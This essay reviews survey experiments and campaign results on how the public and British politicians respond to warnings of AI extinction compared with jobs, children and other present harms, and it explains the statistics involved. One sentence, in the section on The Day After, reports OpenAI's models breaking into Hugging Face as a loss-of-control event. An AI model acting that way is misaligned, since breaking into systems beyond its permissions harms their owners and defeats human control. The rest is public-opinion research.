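Americans have not all reacted to AI news in the same way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups had access to the same chatbots and lived through the same events, so the difference must come partly from what they read, whom they trust and what their politicians tell them. Non-profits therefore have room to influence how people interpret the news.

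The number of people an organisation can reach limits how much it can change national opinion. One percentage point of UK adults is more than half a million people. The 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools to contact lawmakers included Americans, and the largest London marches attracted hundreds. Even if all of them had been indifferent beforehand, persuading them would not have shown up in a national poll. To change national opinion directly, an organisation would have to reach people through television, newspapers or very popular videos, where its message competes with everyone else's.

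If polls showed no change in concern about AI, campaigning could still have worked by stopping concern from falling. AI companies spend heavily on persuading people that their products are useful, and people who use a chatbot every week without trouble may gradually relax. Even if researchers surveyed the same people every few months and asked which campaigns they had seen, they would have trouble telling whether the campaigns had affected concern, because people who notice warnings about AI are often already worried.

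## Experiments on what changes people's minds about AI risk

A survey experiment can isolate the effect of one message, whereas a national poll cannot separate the effects of news and campaigns. Researchers divide participants into groups at random, show each group a different text or film, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups should begin with much the same mix of ages, politics and worries about AI. If people who read about extinction then answer differently on average from a control group that read nothing, the reading is very probably the reason.

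Whether a difference is larger than chance would produce depends on the size of the groups and on how much people's answers vary. Suppose two groups of 750 people rate a danger from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation of their answers, a measure of spread, is one point. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(1² / 750 + 1² / 750) ≈ 0.052,

which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 points. A difference of 0.28 points would be well outside that margin, but it would still be a modest change. It is what would happen if 28 people in every 100 moved up one step on the scale and the other 72 stayed where they were.

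Survey experiments are also rather artificial. Participants are paid to read the message, usually once, and answer questions minutes later. In ordinary life they might scroll past it, see its argument repeatedly, which could strengthen the effect, or hear a minister rebut it, which could cancel the effect. Unless the researchers question people again weeks later, they cannot tell whether the effect lasted. Some participants will also guess what the study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want.

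### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individuals. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced their samples for ideology and gender. Only 1,500 of the participants were in the UK, all of them in the second experiment, and the rest were in the United States.

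One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers and a third about AI's benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

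The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
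| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look true by chance if the headlines did nothing, so the adjusted P values set a stricter standard.

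Reading about catastrophe made people more inclined to think AI could cause one, at least on the five-point scale. It did not reliably reduce their worry about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it slightly increased their belief that AI could cause such harms, perhaps because one frightening story about a technology makes others easier to believe.

Only the second experiment found any sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. Participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment and found no drop, but everyone in that experiment was American. The second experiment was the only one with British participants, who made up half the sample, and the article combines the answers from the two countries. The third experiment therefore cannot show whether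 the earlier drop was a chance result among British participants.

The repeat's estimate of +0.11 had an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for the effect among Americans therefore runs from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40. That excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment, but not a small one.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

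Participants can give every danger a high score on a rating scale, but a government has limited parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about one AI risk distracts individuals from others, but notes that they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. The British government, for example, changed AISI's work when it told the institute not to deal with bias, and this could have happened without any change in how seriously the public took bias.

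In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", a claim that does not go beyond what the experiments support.

### Articles and videos about extinction

Campaigners usually hope people will read or watch something longer than five headlines. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes a study in which Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, showed articles and videos to American and Dutch participants. They answered a question about AI's existential risk on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after seeing an article or video. Georgiadis also compared the two formats, looked at whether length and trust in the source mattered, and asked people how likely they were to vote for a moratorium on AI.

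The before-and-after scores compare people with their earlier selves, whereas Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had seen headlines with others who had seen none. In a before-and-after comparison, the first question can influence the second answer. Someone who has just had to think about AI and extinction, perhaps for the first time, might give a higher number ten minutes later even after watching an unrelated film. To measure this effect, researchers need a control group that watches an unrelated film and answers the question before and after it.

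Since December 2022 the Observatory has also measured awareness with an open question, quoted in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Respondents list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. The question does not mention AI, so it identifies people who think of the danger unprompted. YouGov's British respondents chose from a list that included AI.

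In the survey that gives the article its title, 24% of respondents counted as aware. The sample was 300 people from Prolific, who were not a random sample of Americans. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A commenter on Georgiadis's study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This skew matters less for measuring how much a film changes people's answers, unless liberals and conservatives react differently to the film. They might, since YouGov recently found concern rising among American liberals but not conservatives.

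An increase in mentions of AI on the open question straight after a film would be hard to interpret. Anyone who has just watched ten minutes about AI and extinction will probably think of AI when asked what could cause extinction, whether or not the film was convincing. The same question is more informative weeks later, when people have had time to forget the film. Even then, someone could list AI third and still think the chance of it causing extinction was tiny, or see no need for a law.

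Two other studies suggest what makes a warning effective. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested short stories that researchers had drafted with ChatGPT and then edited. It concludes that vivid stories may work well, particularly if they "put a human face to the risks". *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* presents an Oxford master's dissertation that studied 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most in making people think the risk was high. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for increasing support for it.

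If the Oxford result applies in Britain, a campaign that only frightens people may do little to increase their support for a new law. ControlAI also offers a remedy, but it has to persuade people that a British ban would help even though companies could continue the work abroad.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation thinks campaigners should talk to the public about something other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to create a mass movement and that campaigners should start with jobs, children and relationships. Two of its four authors work at the foundation. The paper combines a long review of other people's research with a new test of messages, and the two parts are very different as evidence.

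The review gives three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject. People avoid reminders of their own death, and such reminders may make them cling more firmly to their existing views. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. They also pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which is difficult with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

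Trippenbach and colleagues support this with data on Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news reports about people who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until one of these cases, the death of the American teenager Adam Raine, became prominent in August 2025.

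The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence for the psychological mechanisms in the case of AI, and that search data are volatile. The first mechanism also doesn't easily explain why the suicide stories attracted enormous interest, since they are about death too. People may be willing to think about death when it happens to someone they can picture, in which case the main problem with extinction is that it is abstract.

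One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. By the same reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI should become more persuasive once people have seen something like it happen. The paper came out eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The tens of thousands of people who signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026 were responding to the kind of warning that the paper had found ineffective.

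The new data come from an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This method is called maximum difference scaling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), which makes the ranking fairly precise for a survey this small.

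Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which also suggests that mentioning death is not enough by itself to put people off. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose stops them from calling every message important, and the scores show how strongly they preferred some messages to others. But the test had no control group, so it cannot show whether any message made people more willing to act. The extinction messages might have come last and still been more effective than no message. Respondents also had to predict what would move them to act, which people are not very good at, and were not then asked to act.

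Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can have a large effect on the theme's average. A single message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, people would have picked the theme as best and worst about equally often.

The foundation's own focus groups also suggest that the winning theme, jobs, may worry people a great deal without bringing them to a march. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

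Even if everyday concerns do mobilise people, campaigners worried about extinction still need the resulting laws to cover advanced AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They admit that it could equally lead only to age limits on chatbots. That would be at least a partial success for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants protection from everyday harms for its own sake, but it would achieve almost nothing of what ControlAI wants.

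The paper also casts doubt on the claim that concern about loss of control had halved. Citing surveys that include the foundation's own, it says this concern was "holding steady" at around 60%.

### A British trial of eleven arguments

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in 2026. In ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, it describes a randomised controlled trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 participants. The arguments covered subjects including surveillance, biased algorithms, job losses and extinction. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, while job losses ranked much lower and extinction last. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was.

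According to an online essay about the trial, the participants were all British adults and the Lab had registered its plans in advance. The essay reports that, on an index of willingness to act, arguments about environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. If the index sets the best argument at 100, these scores do not mean that environmental messages were seven times as effective as extinction messages. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though the overall figure doesn't show which arguments persuaded them.

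If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each one. If a quarter of them signed, the margin of error on the difference between two arguments would be nearly 7 percentage points. The trial could then distinguish the best arguments from the worst, but might not reliably rank arguments with similar results. The finding about anger needs more caution, because the Lab could randomly assign arguments but not emotions. People who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

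Extinction was the least mobilising theme for the general public in both the British and American tests. Jobs came first in America but well down the list in Britain. This could reflect a difference between the countries or between the methods, since the American survey asked people to compare messages and the British trial measured willingness to act. The focus groups' remarks about retraining would explain why jobs do better when people compare messages than when they are tested on willingness to act. Environmental harm was not among the six American themes, so nobody can say how it would have ranked there.

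Some of the Lab's funders also have an interest in the results. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for this research, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors. The fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups that organise around data centres and AI. Random assignment and advance registration make it harder to produce a result that suits funders, but the Lab still wrote the 11 arguments, and an especially well-written one about water use could have affected the results. In the proposal, the Lab warns that messages which work in an experiment may fail to mobilise people outside it.

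Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights tested five policy messages on the public in their UK survey. The results can help a politician choose which AI policy to talk about, but the test did not compare extinction with everyday harms as reasons to act.

### Persuading the public and persuading politicians

The argument that talking about extinction can persuade people rests mainly on ControlAI's results in Parliament. Its staff raised the subject with parliamentarians, and nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed its statement after a meeting.

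ControlAI also uses the extinction message with the public. *Sign our open statement* begins with warnings from scientists and company heads that AI "threatens human extinction" and asks governments for immediate binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous models. It invites people to join more than 200,000 others. The signatories are not necessarily all British, and signing a web page takes little effort, but the number shows that many people will respond to an extinction message if enough of them see it. The experiments don't contradict this, because a message that appeals to one person in a hundred would do badly in a sample of 1,000 but could still collect hundreds of thousands of signatures from an audience of tens of millions.

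Average scores can also hide a message's effect on the people a campaign most needs. Suppose 1,000 people read about jobs, and 50 sign a petition but only one becomes a regular volunteer. Another 1,000 read about extinction, and 20 sign but five become regular volunteers. The jobs message would score higher on any of the tests described here, but a small organisation such as PauseAI UK might sensibly prefer the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already in AI safety are unusual in having been moved to act by warnings of mortal danger.

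The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues want enough voters to care about AI that politicians cannot ignore it. ControlAI approaches politicians directly, and they are used to hearing about unlikely national disasters and can do something about them. A briefing also gives staff time to explain the argument and answer objections, whereas the experiments used short messages. Parliamentarians who accept a briefing are also likely to be unusually receptive, and ControlAI's statement is mild.

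Nobody seems to have tested the two approaches on the same group of politicians. ControlAI could do so cheaply by randomly assigning half its briefings to open with extinction and half with a present harm such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks, then making the same request in each. If both openings produced about as many signatures, the meeting itself and the modest request would better explain ControlAI's success than the subject of extinction.
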